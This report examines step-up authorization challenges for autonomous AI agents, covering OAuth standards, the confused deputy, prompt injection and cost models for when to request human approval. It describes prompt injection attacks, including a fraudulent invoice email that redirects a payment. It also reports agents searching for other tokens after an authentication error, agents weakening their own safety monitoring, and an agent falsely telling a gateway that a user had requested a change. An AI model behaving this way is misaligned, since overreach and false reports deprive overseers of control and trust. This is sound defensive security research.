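# Step-up challenges for autonomous AI agents: human approval, justification, delegated authority and attestation

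## Step-up challenges for people, and what changes when the caller is an agent

A step-up challenge is a response from an online service that tells the caller what further proof the service needs before it will allow a request. For example, a bank may ask a customer who has already logged in for a fingerprint before it sends money to a new payee. Google sometimes presents a "verify-it's-you" challenge when a user of a business account it hosts attempts a sensitive action, and it disallows the action if the user can't supply the requested information. Such challenges let a service handle ordinary requests quickly and require more proof only for the few that look risky.

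AI agents now make requests of this kind on people's behalf. An agent is a program in which a language model reads material, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. It is much less clear what further proof a service should require from an agent than from a person.

The vocabulary comes mostly from OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program use a person's account on another without holding the password. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The service (OAuth calls it the "resource server") holds the resource, such as a mailbox or a bank account, and decides whether to allow a request. With each request the agent presents an access token, a credential showing what it is allowed to do. The token carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail". A separate system, the authorization server, issues the token, usually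 after the principal has logged in.

Authentication identifies the caller, and authorization determines what the caller may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the two because they fail in different ways. A service can identify the agent that sent a request and still be unable to establish whether that agent may take the requested action for a particular person.

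### The OAuth step-up standard

Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, set out the standard form of the exchange, which engineers know as RFC 9470. One of their motivating cases is an online shop that wants a stronger login for purchases above some threshold, where the shop works out the threshold itself as requests come in. The authorization server issued the token earlier and knows nothing of the threshold, so the shop needs a way to send the caller back for more. The exchange has six steps:

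1. The client, meaning the program that calls the service, requests a resource and presents its access token.
2. The service finds that the login behind the token was too weak or too old. It refuses the request with the web's status code 401 ("Unauthorized"), the error `insufficient_user_authentication`, and a description of the login it requires.
3. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server with those requirements.
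4. The user logs in as required, and the authorization server issues a new token that contains or points to a record of that login.
5. The client repeats its original request with the new token.
6. The service checks the record and, if the login meets its requirements, returns the resource.

Two fields carry the requirements. `acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of login, in order of preference, as labels that the authorization server recognises. Bertocci and Campbell warn against treating these labels as a universal ranking of strength, since a "level" is just a login method that a given service accepts. `max_age` gives the maximum number of seconds since the user last responded to a login prompt, so a value of 5 in effect requires a new login. The new token has two matching fields, `acr` for the kind of login and `auth_time` for its time. Renewing a token changes neither field, so a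 client cannot use renewal to make an old login look recent. If the user cannot log in as required, the authorization server should return an error instead of a weaker token, because otherwise the client could get stuck in a loop of requesting tokens and having them rejected.

The standard does not specify how a service decides that a request needs a challenge, and it leaves the login itself to a separate layer. Bertocci and Campbell forbid using the document "to position OAuth as an authentication protocol". The exchange produces a trustworthy record of how and when a user logged in. Apart from the scope, nothing in their sample token relates to the purchase that triggered the challenge.

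### Why the challenge works for people

This is usually enough for people because the extra proof is kept separately from the password. If the password leaks in a data breach, or its owner types it into a fake login page, the owner still has their phone. Security engineers call these separate proofs "factors". The value of a second factor depends on how independent it is of the first. Stealing one should not bring a thief any closer to having the other.

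The best large measurement is *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, by Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues at Google and New York University (2019). They used records of stolen Google credentials to find hijackers' login attempts from early 2018, then checked whether the hijackers got past Google's challenge. The data cover 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers targeting a particular victim. A separate sample shows how people fared when they logged in from an unfamiliar device. Presumably almost all of them were the real account owners.

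| Challenge | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped | Users on an unfamiliar device who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% | 38% |
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% | 62% |
| Code to a backup email address | 92% | too few cases | 5% |
| Stating the registered phone number | 26% | 50% | 65% |
| Stating the last login location | 10% | too few cases | 77% |

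The bottom rows show what happens when the second proof is not independent of the first. A phisher who can trick someone into typing a password can trick them into typing a phone number on the same page, and so gets both proofs at once. Doerfler and colleagues think the gap between phone prompts and text messages comes from what the user sees. A text message contains only a code, while the prompt shows the type and location of the device used in the sign-in attempt, so the user can notice that the device is not theirs.

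The pass rates in the last column are low partly because they count people who gave up or switched to another kind of challenge as failures, and more than 97% of users got into their accounts within a short time. A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only attackers Google already knew about, and some of the bots may only have been testing passwords.

According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), phishing-resistant login methods stop over 99% of password attacks, even when the attacker has the correct password. Microsoft also described a surge in malware that steals session tokens, the credentials a browser keeps after a successful login. An attacker with a stolen token may never face a login prompt. Microsoft (2026) still counted phishing-resistant login among the best safeguards, and added that identity controls now have to cover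 agents as well as people.

### The right agent with the right token

Suppose a company lets an agent pay supplier invoices of up to €5,000. An email arrives, apparently from a regular supplier, with an invoice for €4,800 and new bank account details. The agent sends a payment request to the payment service with its access token.

The payment service receives the same request whether the supplier has really changed banks or a fraudster wrote the email saying so. In both cases, the agent is genuine, the token is valid, the scope is right and the amount is under the limit.

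If the service flags the new bank account as suspicious and requires the agent to authenticate again, the agent will pass by proving that it holds its secret key or by fetching a fresh token. It will pass whether the supplier has moved banks or the email is a fraud. A login challenge distinguishes an account holder from a thief because the thief lacks something the account holder has. It can't detect a misdirected agent, which is still the right agent and holds the right token.

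Stronger credentials do not change this. Surapani and colleagues review the available types and write that "a well-identified agent can still misuse valid authority". A token tied to a secret key is less useful if stolen, but it does not prove that the model chose the action for an authorised purpose. A workload identity authenticates the running software, but not the user or task it is serving. Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse to help, since permission to send email does not restrict the recipient or the contents.

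RFC 9470 concerns the user's login, so a service that followed it exactly would send the company's finance manager to a login page and would not authenticate the agent. This is an improvement, since she may well know whether the supplier has changed banks. But the service gets back only a record that she logged in. Unless it also links her code to the amount and the payee, she may never have seen the account number. The new token may also work for other payments. The sample token in the standard has the scope "purchase" and a lifetime of 2,800 seconds, about 47 minutes, and a service that checked only the kind of login would accept it for any purchase during that time. A short `max_age` reduces that time but does not tie the login to one payment.

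### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the company's bills.

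A program becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority for something they have no authority to do themselves. Hardy explains that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the company that installed it, and had no way to keep them apart. Authenticating the compiler would not have helped, because it was the program it appeared to be. Hardy also found no good place for an extra check. A rule against writing to the compiler's directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a rule protecting the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. When he last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

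In the invoice case, the authority to pay comes from the company, but the account number comes from whoever wrote the email. Hardy objected to this arrangement, in which a program learns what to act on through one channel and gets its permission through another. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. For payments, references to the accounts of known suppliers would replace the general permission to pay up to €5,000, so an account number in an email would carry no authority. This would stop the fraud, but it would also block payment to a supplier who really had changed banks, which is the case where a challenge might be worth having.

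### Prompt injection

An engineer could predict what Hardy's compiler would do with a file name. Language models are less predictable deputies because the text they read can change what they try to do. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that diverts it from its principal's task, such as a line in the invoice email addressed to the model rather than the accounts department.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to prevent. SQL injection is an older attack in which a database executes an intruder's data as a command, and programmers can prevent it by keeping data and commands separate. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what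 comes next. He calls these models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never remove the weakness entirely. He recommends limiting what the agent can do, and passes on a rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule seems to me to be sound security engineering, but an agent that followed it could not pay an emailed invoice.

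*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that measured how often such attacks succeed. In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no hint of it. The harmful actions also resembled the agent's ordinary work. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent that was sorting email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Paying a real invoice into the wrong account would be a similar action.

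These rates overstate the everyday danger in some ways. The participants could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, and developers have since released newer ones. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates are per attempt, and successes accumulated at a roughly constant pace throughout the competition. At 0.5%, an attacker succeeds about once in 200 tries, and emails cost very little to send.

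### Seven threats behind one request

An injected instruction is only one possible cause of a bad payment request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated approval system for a coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model. Three further threats involve the credential or the machine: a stolen token, an impostor and a compromised host. The table applies all seven to the invoice and shows whether making the agent authenticate again with a secret key would expose the problem.

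| Threat | In the invoice case | Does authenticating the agent again expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | A thief copies the agent's token and sends a payment request from elsewhere | Yes, if the thief lacks the key |
| Impostor | Another program poses as the company's agent | Yes, if it lacks the key |
| Prompt injection | Text in the email redirects the agent to a fraudster's account | No |
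| Overeager action | The agent changes the supplier's stored bank details, which nobody asked it to do, so that the payment will go through | No |
| Honest mistake | The agent believes a forged invoice, or confuses two suppliers with similar names | No |
| Misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own and uses the invoice as cover | No |
| Compromised host | An attacker controls the machine on which the agent runs, and can use its key there | No |

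A forged invoice can deceive an agent without containing any instructions to the model. The agent can make the same mistake as a busy clerk and accept the new bank details as genuine, and a filter that looks for injected commands would find none.

Overeager behaviour and honest mistakes are also the threats that Anthropic had seen in its own internal use. In one case, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent ran into an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens without asking anyone. The second case matters for step-up challenges because the 401 response of RFC 9470 is itself an authentication error, and an agent trying to finish its task may treat it as an obstacle. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*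 (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

Overreach, meaning any action beyond what the principal asked for or authorised, seems to be getting rarer. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models with goals of their own in practice, though it tests for this in every model it releases.

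### When the agent can reach the second factor

Sending the challenge to the person instead of the agent works as it does when the caller is a person only if the agent cannot answer in the person's place, and it may often be able to. For example, an agent that handles emailed invoices has to read the mailbox they arrive in, and if the payment service sends a one-time code to the same mailbox, the agent can read the code too.

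Doerfler and colleagues saw a version of this among human attackers. Phishers got past 8% of the challenges that sent a code to a backup email address, twice the rate for text messages, probably because some of them already had access to the backup account. Those hijackers had that access by chance, whereas a principal deliberately gives an agent access to the mailbox.

The browser raises the same difficulty. In the third step of RFC 9470, the client sends the user's browser to a login page, on the assumption that a person is using it. An agent that operates its principal's browser may find a saved password there and log in with it. The new token would then record a fresh login by the principal, with a correct `auth_time`, although no person had taken part. An agent could do this without malice, through the kind of persistence that Anthropic recorded.

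A prompt on a separate phone, or a hardware key that someone has to touch, keeps the factors independent as long as the agent cannot access the device. A service can use `acr_values` to require such a method. If it sends a code by email instead, it generally cannot detect whether another person or an agent also reads the mailbox.

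## When a challenge is better than allowing or blocking

Even a challenge that only the right person can answer takes up someone's time, stops some legitimate requests and lets some bad ones through. When a service receives the request to pay €4,800 into a new bank account, it has to decide whether a challenge is worth these drawbacks or whether to allow or block the payment outright. The rule below picks the option with the lowest expected loss. Its derivation is original to this report, since published rules mostly compare only two options.

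### The expected-cost rule

The rule uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that the request is unauthorised, meaning that the principal would not have approved it knowing the facts.
- L is the loss if an unauthorised request goes through.
- B is the loss if the service stops an authorised request, for example by making a payment late.
- c is the cost of asking, mainly the approver's time and the delay.
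- t is the pass rate for authorised requests.
- f is the pass rate for unauthorised requests.

Allowing the request costs pL on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. A challenge always costs c, and it can then go wrong in two ways. An unauthorised request may pass, which adds pfL to the expected cost, or an authorised one may fail, which adds (1 − p)(1 − t)B. The total is:

cost of a challenge = c + pfL + (1 − p)(1 − t)B

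A challenge is cheaper than allowing the request if

p > [c + (1 − t)B] / [(1 − f)L + (1 − t)B]

and cheaper than blocking it if

p < [tB − c] / [tB + fL]

The service should issue a challenge when the risk falls between these limits. Below the lower limit, it should allow the request, which is so likely to be good that a challenge isn't worthwhile. Above the upper limit, it should refuse the request without issuing a challenge.

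Suppose L is 1,000, B is 20 and c is 1. A service with no challenge should allow requests with p up to B/(L + B), or about 2%, and block the rest. At p = 2%, the expected loss is 20.0 from allowing a request and 19.6 from blocking it. The table shows what three challenges would add.

| t | f | t/f | Range of p in which to ask | Cost of asking when p is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.40 | 2.35 | 0.4% to 4% | 10.2 |
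| 0.84 | 0.02 | 42 | 0.4% to 43% | 4.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | None | 21.0 |

The middle row uses rates that *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured for language models acting as approvers. The challenge in that row stops more good requests than the one above it, but it is useful over a far wider range because it lets through so few bad ones.

In the bottom row, the lower limit (2.9%) is above the upper limit (1.9%), so there is no value of p at which the service should ask. More generally, a challenge is most useful where allowing and blocking cost the same. Comparing the costs at that point shows that a range exists only if

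c < (t − f) × LB/(L + B)

In the example, LB/(L + B) is 19.6, so a challenge with a cost of 1 has to pass good requests at least 5 percentage points more often than bad ones. If it passes both equally often (t = f), it is never worth issuing, even at zero cost. For example, making the agent authenticate again doesn't help when the danger is a fraudulent email, because the agent passes every time.

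The likelihood ratio, t/f, measures how strongly a pass suggests that the request was authorised. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of authorisation by this ratio. Suppose that p is 10%, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the request was authorised. A pass in the top row raises them to about 21 to 1, which leaves a 4.5% chance that the request is unauthorised. Blocking is better than allowing when that chance is above 2%, so the service would block the request even after a pass, and the challenge is useless. A pass in the middle row raises the odds to 378 to 1 and lowers the chance that the request is unauthorised to about 0.3%, so the service can allow it.

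For the €4,800 invoice, L is closer to 4,800 if the company cannot get the money back. The challenge in the top row is then the best option only when the chance of fraud is between about 0.08% and 0.9%, and the one in the middle row when it is between about 0.09% and 14%. If one in fifty emailed changes of bank details (2%, an invented figure) were fraudulent, a service should use the middle-row challenge if it had it, and block the payment if it had only the top-row one.

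### Rules with only two options

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) analyses a language model that can either act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a person. The model should ask whenever its estimated chance of error exceeds the person's labour cost divided by the cost of an error, which is 0.1% with the numbers above. This report's lower limit is the same if the person never makes a mistake (t = 1 and f = 0). With the pass rates in the top row of the table, the limit rises to 0.37%.

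*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for a reviewer who is sometimes wrong. In its model, a junior agent finishes its work, then passes the task to a senior one if its confidence is below the senior's reliability minus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from an error. The junior therefore asks less often when the senior is less reliable. But a security challenge needs separate figures for t and f, because a single reliability figure can be misleading when bad requests are rare. If 2% of requests are bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time but catches none of the bad ones.

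### Estimating the risk of a request

A service rarely knows p or L precisely, and errors in these estimates matter. *Act or Escalate?* includes a proof that a systematic bias in the model's estimate of its own accuracy raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

The idea of basing permissions on estimated risk goes back at least to a 2004 report on access to military secrets by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel objected to systems that tried to minimise risk. It proposed that the government first decide how many secret documents it could accept losing in a year. This number had to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk. The government should then share information more widely until it reached that level. The Washington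 Times (2004) reported that the panel wanted to assess the risk of each transaction instead of relying on a fixed label for each document. For example, showing a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving the same person a paper copy.

Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, turned this into a working model at IBM. They defined risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its value (pL in the notation above) and divided the risk scale into bands. The system allows requests below a "soft boundary" and denies those above a "hard boundary". In between, it allows requests but takes precautions, such as extra auditing or running a program in isolation. It can also deduct the excess risk from the user's risk budget, so that users can make occasional exceptions without waiting for approval and the organisation can cap the total risk.

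The expected-cost rule can be used to set these boundaries when the precaution is a challenge. With the example costs and the pass rates in the top row, the soft boundary is at an expected loss of about 3.7 and the hard boundary is at about 43. With the pass rates in the middle row, the boundaries are about 4.3 and 429. A better challenge hardly changes the point at which the service should start issuing challenges, but greatly raises the point at which it should refuse outright.

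Cheng and colleagues called their assignment of probabilities a guess, and added that all access control policies are guesses. They first ranked requests by how likely misuse seemed, using a numerical index, and then assigned probabilities that rose with the index. For secret documents, they used a "temptation index" that increased with the document's sensitivity and decreased with the reader's security clearance. They used an S-shaped curve to convert this index into P1, the probability of a deliberate leak. They estimated P2, the probability of an accidental leak, separately and combined the two as P1 + P2 − P1P2, which is the chance of at least one leak if the two are independent. The advantage of their method is that the guesses are written down, so an organisation can correct them as evidence comes in.

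Few organisations adopted the approach. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RATION* that this was because ordinary permissions worked well enough for people, who act fairly slowly and can face consequences for misuse. They argue that the case for it is stronger with agents, which act at machine speed and are not deterred by the threat of punishment.

### Triggers

Most policies for agents use triggers instead of calculating probabilities. Triggers are easily checked facts that suggest p or L is high. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a program that checks an agent's requests before carrying them out. Its policy can require approval for payments over a set amount, destructive actions and first-time recipients. A first-time recipient mainly suggests that p is high, while a large payment or an irreversible action raises L.

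The invoice is for less than the company's €5,000 limit, and the supplier's name is familiar. A service that checked only the amount and the name would pay it. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway applies its first-time check to every recipient and account in the request, so a new account number triggers a challenge even when it appears beside a known name.

Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should ask a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds its spending limit. The guide counts purchases as irreversible. If a company treated supplier payments the same way, the agent would have to ask about every invoice, including a monthly bill that has not changed in years. Irreversibility makes a mistake more harmful, but it is not evidence that a particular request is a mistake.

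*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) proposes using a language model to score each plan for risk and for the model's own uncertainty. The system approves a plan automatically only if both scores are below their thresholds. In one example, an agent responding to a security incident wants to change a firewall rule (risk 9.5 out of 10) and restore a database from backup (7.0). The plan receives the higher risk score, 9.5, which exceeds the threshold of 8.0. Its uncertainty of 0.75 also exceeds the threshold of 0.6, so the system sends the plan to a human analyst.

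A language model can weigh circumstances that nobody anticipated when writing the policy, but the text it reads can also mislead it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against relying on a model to classify risk if it has read the untrusted content behind the request. An email that persuaded an agent to make a payment could also persuade a second model that the payment was routine. AWS recommends making the final decision with fixed rules based on the type of action and current signals such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. A model's assessment can be one input to those rules.

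The agent's own account of a request is also a weak signal. Under Kodathala and colleagues' policy, the gateway can ask for approval when an agent acts on its own initiative, but it relies on the agent to report whether a user asked for the action. In one test, an agent falsely claimed that a user had requested a change to its stored memory, and the gateway allowed the change without asking for approval. The researchers therefore do not count this trigger as a defence.

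Some actions should stay forbidden however low their risk score. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a ban on sending personal data outside the organisation without explicit approval. The score should only decide whether an action that the rules already permit needs an additional check.

### Limits on totals

A threshold for single payments does not limit what an agent spends in total. Ten payments of €480 add up to €4,800, but none would reach a threshold of €500. Services therefore also need aggregate limits on the number or total value of actions over a period.

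Kodathala and colleagues tested a scenario in which a compromised agent splits a large payment into small ones. Adding an aggregate limit cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. Their default limit is five actions or $200 in ten minutes, counting everything the agent does for a user except reading. An agent that crosses it needs new approval, even if the user has given standing approval for similar actions.

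These figures would suit an occasional shopper better than an accounts department, whose agent might cross the limit at the start of every payment run. A ten-minute window limits only the rate of spending, so a company would still need a daily or monthly cap on the total. The finance manager could set these limits based on the usual size and timing of the company's payments.

RATION, which Du and colleagues built, applies the same idea to actions other than payments. In one of their examples, an agent has permission to restart a service, and an attacker's text in a log file leads it to do so repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline.

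Before a task begins, a language model in RATION extracts limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum for each transfer or a maximum total number of emails. A separate program with fixed rules then checks every action against these limits. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks with prompt injection attacks, the attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time without a defence. Limits on individual actions reduced this to 22.4%, and adding limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%. In the telecoms part of another benchmark, limits on totals reduced attack success only from 17.2% to 14.7%.

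RATION also compares the agent with past runs of similar tasks. It counts tool calls (requests the agent makes to other software), calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text processed. If any count is higher than in 95% of normal past runs, RATION pauses the agent and prompts it to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half to avoid repeatedly interrupting the agent at the same point. On AgentDyn, adding this step to RATION's restrictions on which tools the agent could use reduced attack success from 5.9% to 1.4%. Task completion without an attack fell from 70% to 63%, but the margin of error was about 12 points, so the drop may be due to chance.

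The controls also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, the user asked for a web page that did not exist. Undefended agents responded unsafely in 83% of runs, for example by trying addresses the user hadn't asked for, while agents under RATION never responded unsafely.

### When asking more often lowers safety

The expected-cost rule treats c, t and f as fixed. With human approvers, all three may depend on how often the service asks. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", and Surapani and colleagues expect that too many confirmations will make approval mechanical.

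Suppose a tired approver begins to let through 80% of bad requests in the challenge with t = 0.94 and f = 0.40. Under the rule, the range in which the service should ask shrinks from 0.4–4% to 1.1–2.2%, and it disappears if f goes above about 0.89. A service that adds prompts for low-risk requests may therefore weaken the prompts it needs for risky ones.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. An automated guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. Turan set the penalty for letting through the worst actions at 50 times the penalty for a false alarm. With a reviewer who never tires, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask the reviewer about almost every action.

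He then modeled a reviewer who tires. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. Each further review reduces reliability by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches the minimum at the 65th review and from then on misses 80% of dangerous actions. The table compares the safest policy for each capacity with asking about everything.

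| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when there were 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent 26%, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. At 250 harmless actions, both guards failed equally often. Sending fewer actions for review therefore meant the attacker needed more harmless actions, but it did not remove the weakness.

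These figures come from a model of reviewer fatigue, with no human participants. Turan points out that the model produces a best level below 100% because it assumes the reviewer tires. The high failure rates also reflect a weak guard and a hard set of actions. The labels are debatable, because one person decided which actions were dangerous. When Turan had a language model judge the same actions in three roles, it called 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one.

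Kodathala and colleagues also simulated fatigue, but they compared policies that prompt the approver about different kinds of action. In each session an agent carried out ten tasks, and every prompt made the approver more likely to approve the next one. Under their central assumptions, attacks succeeded 62% of the time with no prompts, 35% with prompts about everything, and 31% with prompts only about amounts and new payees.

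The attack success rates of 35% and 31% are close, but the attacks succeeded in very different ways. Under the selective policy, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions allowed without a prompt, and only about 6 came from attacks that the approver saw and approved. The approver did much better with fewer prompts, but many of the actions that mattered were never sent for approval. The fatigue rates are again assumptions, and different rates change which policy comes out best, so the simulation cannot establish which policy a company should choose. It does suggest checking which actions a policy leaves out before reducing the number of prompts.

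Questions also delay one another, which raises c. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. They prove that no policy that treats each task separately is always optimal, because the cost of a question depends on which others are waiting. Their own policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

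In their model, questions are about missing information, such as an unstated delivery date, and every answer is correct. An agent may also withdraw a question if it finds the answer in its records first. A payment service could not safely allow this for a security challenge, because an agent that believed the forged invoice might treat the email as the answer and withdraw the challenge. Another of their results does apply to security challenges. An agent with other work to do can often ask earlier, because it can keep working while it waits. The accounts agent could pay the rest of the day's invoices while the finance manager checks the new account number.

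## How a service tells an agent what is missing

When the payment service holds the €4,800 payment, it has to tell the agent's software what would release the payment. A customer can work out what to do from "please contact your bank", but a program needs an error code it recognises, a description of the missing proof and an address where it can get that proof. If the refusal is vague, the language model has to guess, and it may guess badly. One agent at Anthropic, for example, met an authentication error and began searching for other tokens.

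RFC 9470 covers the case where the missing proof is a stronger or more recent login. Other standards and drafts cover permissions, claims and approvals.

### Asking for a wider scope

RFC 6750, the 2012 standard for presenting OAuth tokens, defines the error `insufficient_scope`. A service returns it when a token is valid but lacks a permission the request needs, and can list the required scopes.

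The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, uses this error for "step-up authorization." Under the July 2026 version of the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server refuses the request with status code 403 ("Forbidden") and lists the scopes the action needs. It should list them all in one message, since naming one at a time would make the client repeat the exchange. The client adds these scopes to the ones it requested earlier, asks the authorization server for a token covering the whole set, and tries again. A client acting for a user should attempt this exchange, while one acting on its own behalf may give up.

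The invoice agent already has the scope for making payments, but the payment service could define a separate scope for paying new accounts, because MCP lets a server work out the required scopes from the details of a request. However, a token with that scope would let the agent pay any new account, and the authorization server might issue it without consulting anyone. The error has no field for an account number and no way to require a person's decision.

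An MCP server can't require a fresh login either. *MCP* (2026), an article by WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that MCP has not adopted RFC 9470 or any of its fields. A server may instead respond to an old login by demanding a wider scope, because that is the challenge the protocol offers. The agent would then gain permissions just when the old login made it doubtful that anyone was supervising it.

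### Asking for claims: User-Managed Access

User-Managed Access (UMA) 2.0 extends OAuth to cases where the owner of a resource is absent when someone else wants to use it. *User-Managed Access (UMA) 2.0 Grant for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Maler, Richer and Hardjono, 2019) describes an exchange in which the authorization server can request more information or wait for the owner. The owner can write the access policy at any time beforehand.

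Suppose the company is the resource owner and its finance manager makes decisions for it. Its policy requires the purchasing system to confirm the bank details of any new payee, and refers mismatches to her. The exchange could go as follows:

1. The agent asks the payment service to pay €4,800 into the new account.
2. The payment service registers this payment with the authorization server as a resource and receives a permission ticket, which is a reference to the permission the agent needs. It refuses the request with a 401 and gives the agent the ticket and the authorization server's address.
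3. The agent sends the ticket to the authorization server with any claims it already has. A claim is a statement about someone or something, such as "this agent works for the accounts department", from an issuer that the authorization server trusts.
4. The authorization server checks the claims against the policy and finds no confirmation of the bank details. It returns the error `need_info` with a new ticket and a description of the missing claim, including its name, its format and the issuers it will accept.
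5. The agent gets a signed copy of the supplier's record from the purchasing system and sends it with the new ticket. The record still has the old account number. The authorization server returns `request_submitted`, meaning that the owner has to decide, along with another ticket and possibly a minimum time to wait before asking again.
6. The finance manager phones the supplier on a number she already has. If the supplier confirms the change, she approves the payment, the agent collects a token the next time it asks, and the payment service accepts the repeated request. If the supplier knows nothing about it, she refuses and the authorization server returns `request_denied`.

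In step 4, the authorization server could also have supplied a web address where a person could, for example, log in. Kantara Initiative, the industry group that publishes UMA, includes both methods of collecting claims in its sample flow.

The authorization server can usefully name a source of evidence other than the email, but that evidence is only as independent as its source. If an overeager agent had already changed the supplier's stored bank details, the purchasing system would sign a record that matched the fraudulent invoice.

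UMA also has no standard fields for an amount or a payee. A ticket refers to resources and scopes, so if the payment service had registered "payments" as one resource instead of this payment separately, the token could have covered other payments too. In the implementation documented in Red Hat's *User-Managed Access*, a ticket can hold other information about the request, and only the service can create tickets.

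### Continuing a pending request: GNAP

The Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP) is separate from OAuth and has a more flexible request format. It lets a request for access stay open while the parties work out what the request requires (Richer and Imbault, 2024).

The client first describes the access it wants, such as one payment of €4,800 to a particular account. If the authorization server needs a person to decide, it returns a way to reach them, such as a link, and a separate address and credential for continuing the request. The client uses that address and credential to collect a token after the person has decided. If the person is somewhere else, as a finance manager might be, the client can check back periodically. The continuation credential works only with the client's own key, so another program that copied it could not collect the token.

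GNAP lets the client change a pending request. This suits negotiation, but the authorization server must ensure that the finance manager's approval covers the final version. GNAP also limits what the service can tell the client. When the service refuses a request, it can point the client to the authorization server and supply an opaque reference to the access required. The authorization server must know what the reference means and, unlike in UMA, it has no standard list of required claims to send back.

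### Drafts from 2025 and 2026

Several proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, come closer to what the payment service needs. Anyone can submit a proposal as a draft, which expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. An IETF working group may then adopt the draft, which is an early step towards a standard.

A general challenge proved hard to define. Lombardo, who led an earlier proposal, the IETF draft *STEPZ* (2025), described two difficulties on the OAuth mailing list (2026). One was determining how many kinds of demand a service might make. The other was deciding where to put the demand, since MCP already uses the response body for its own messages and the headers have limited space.

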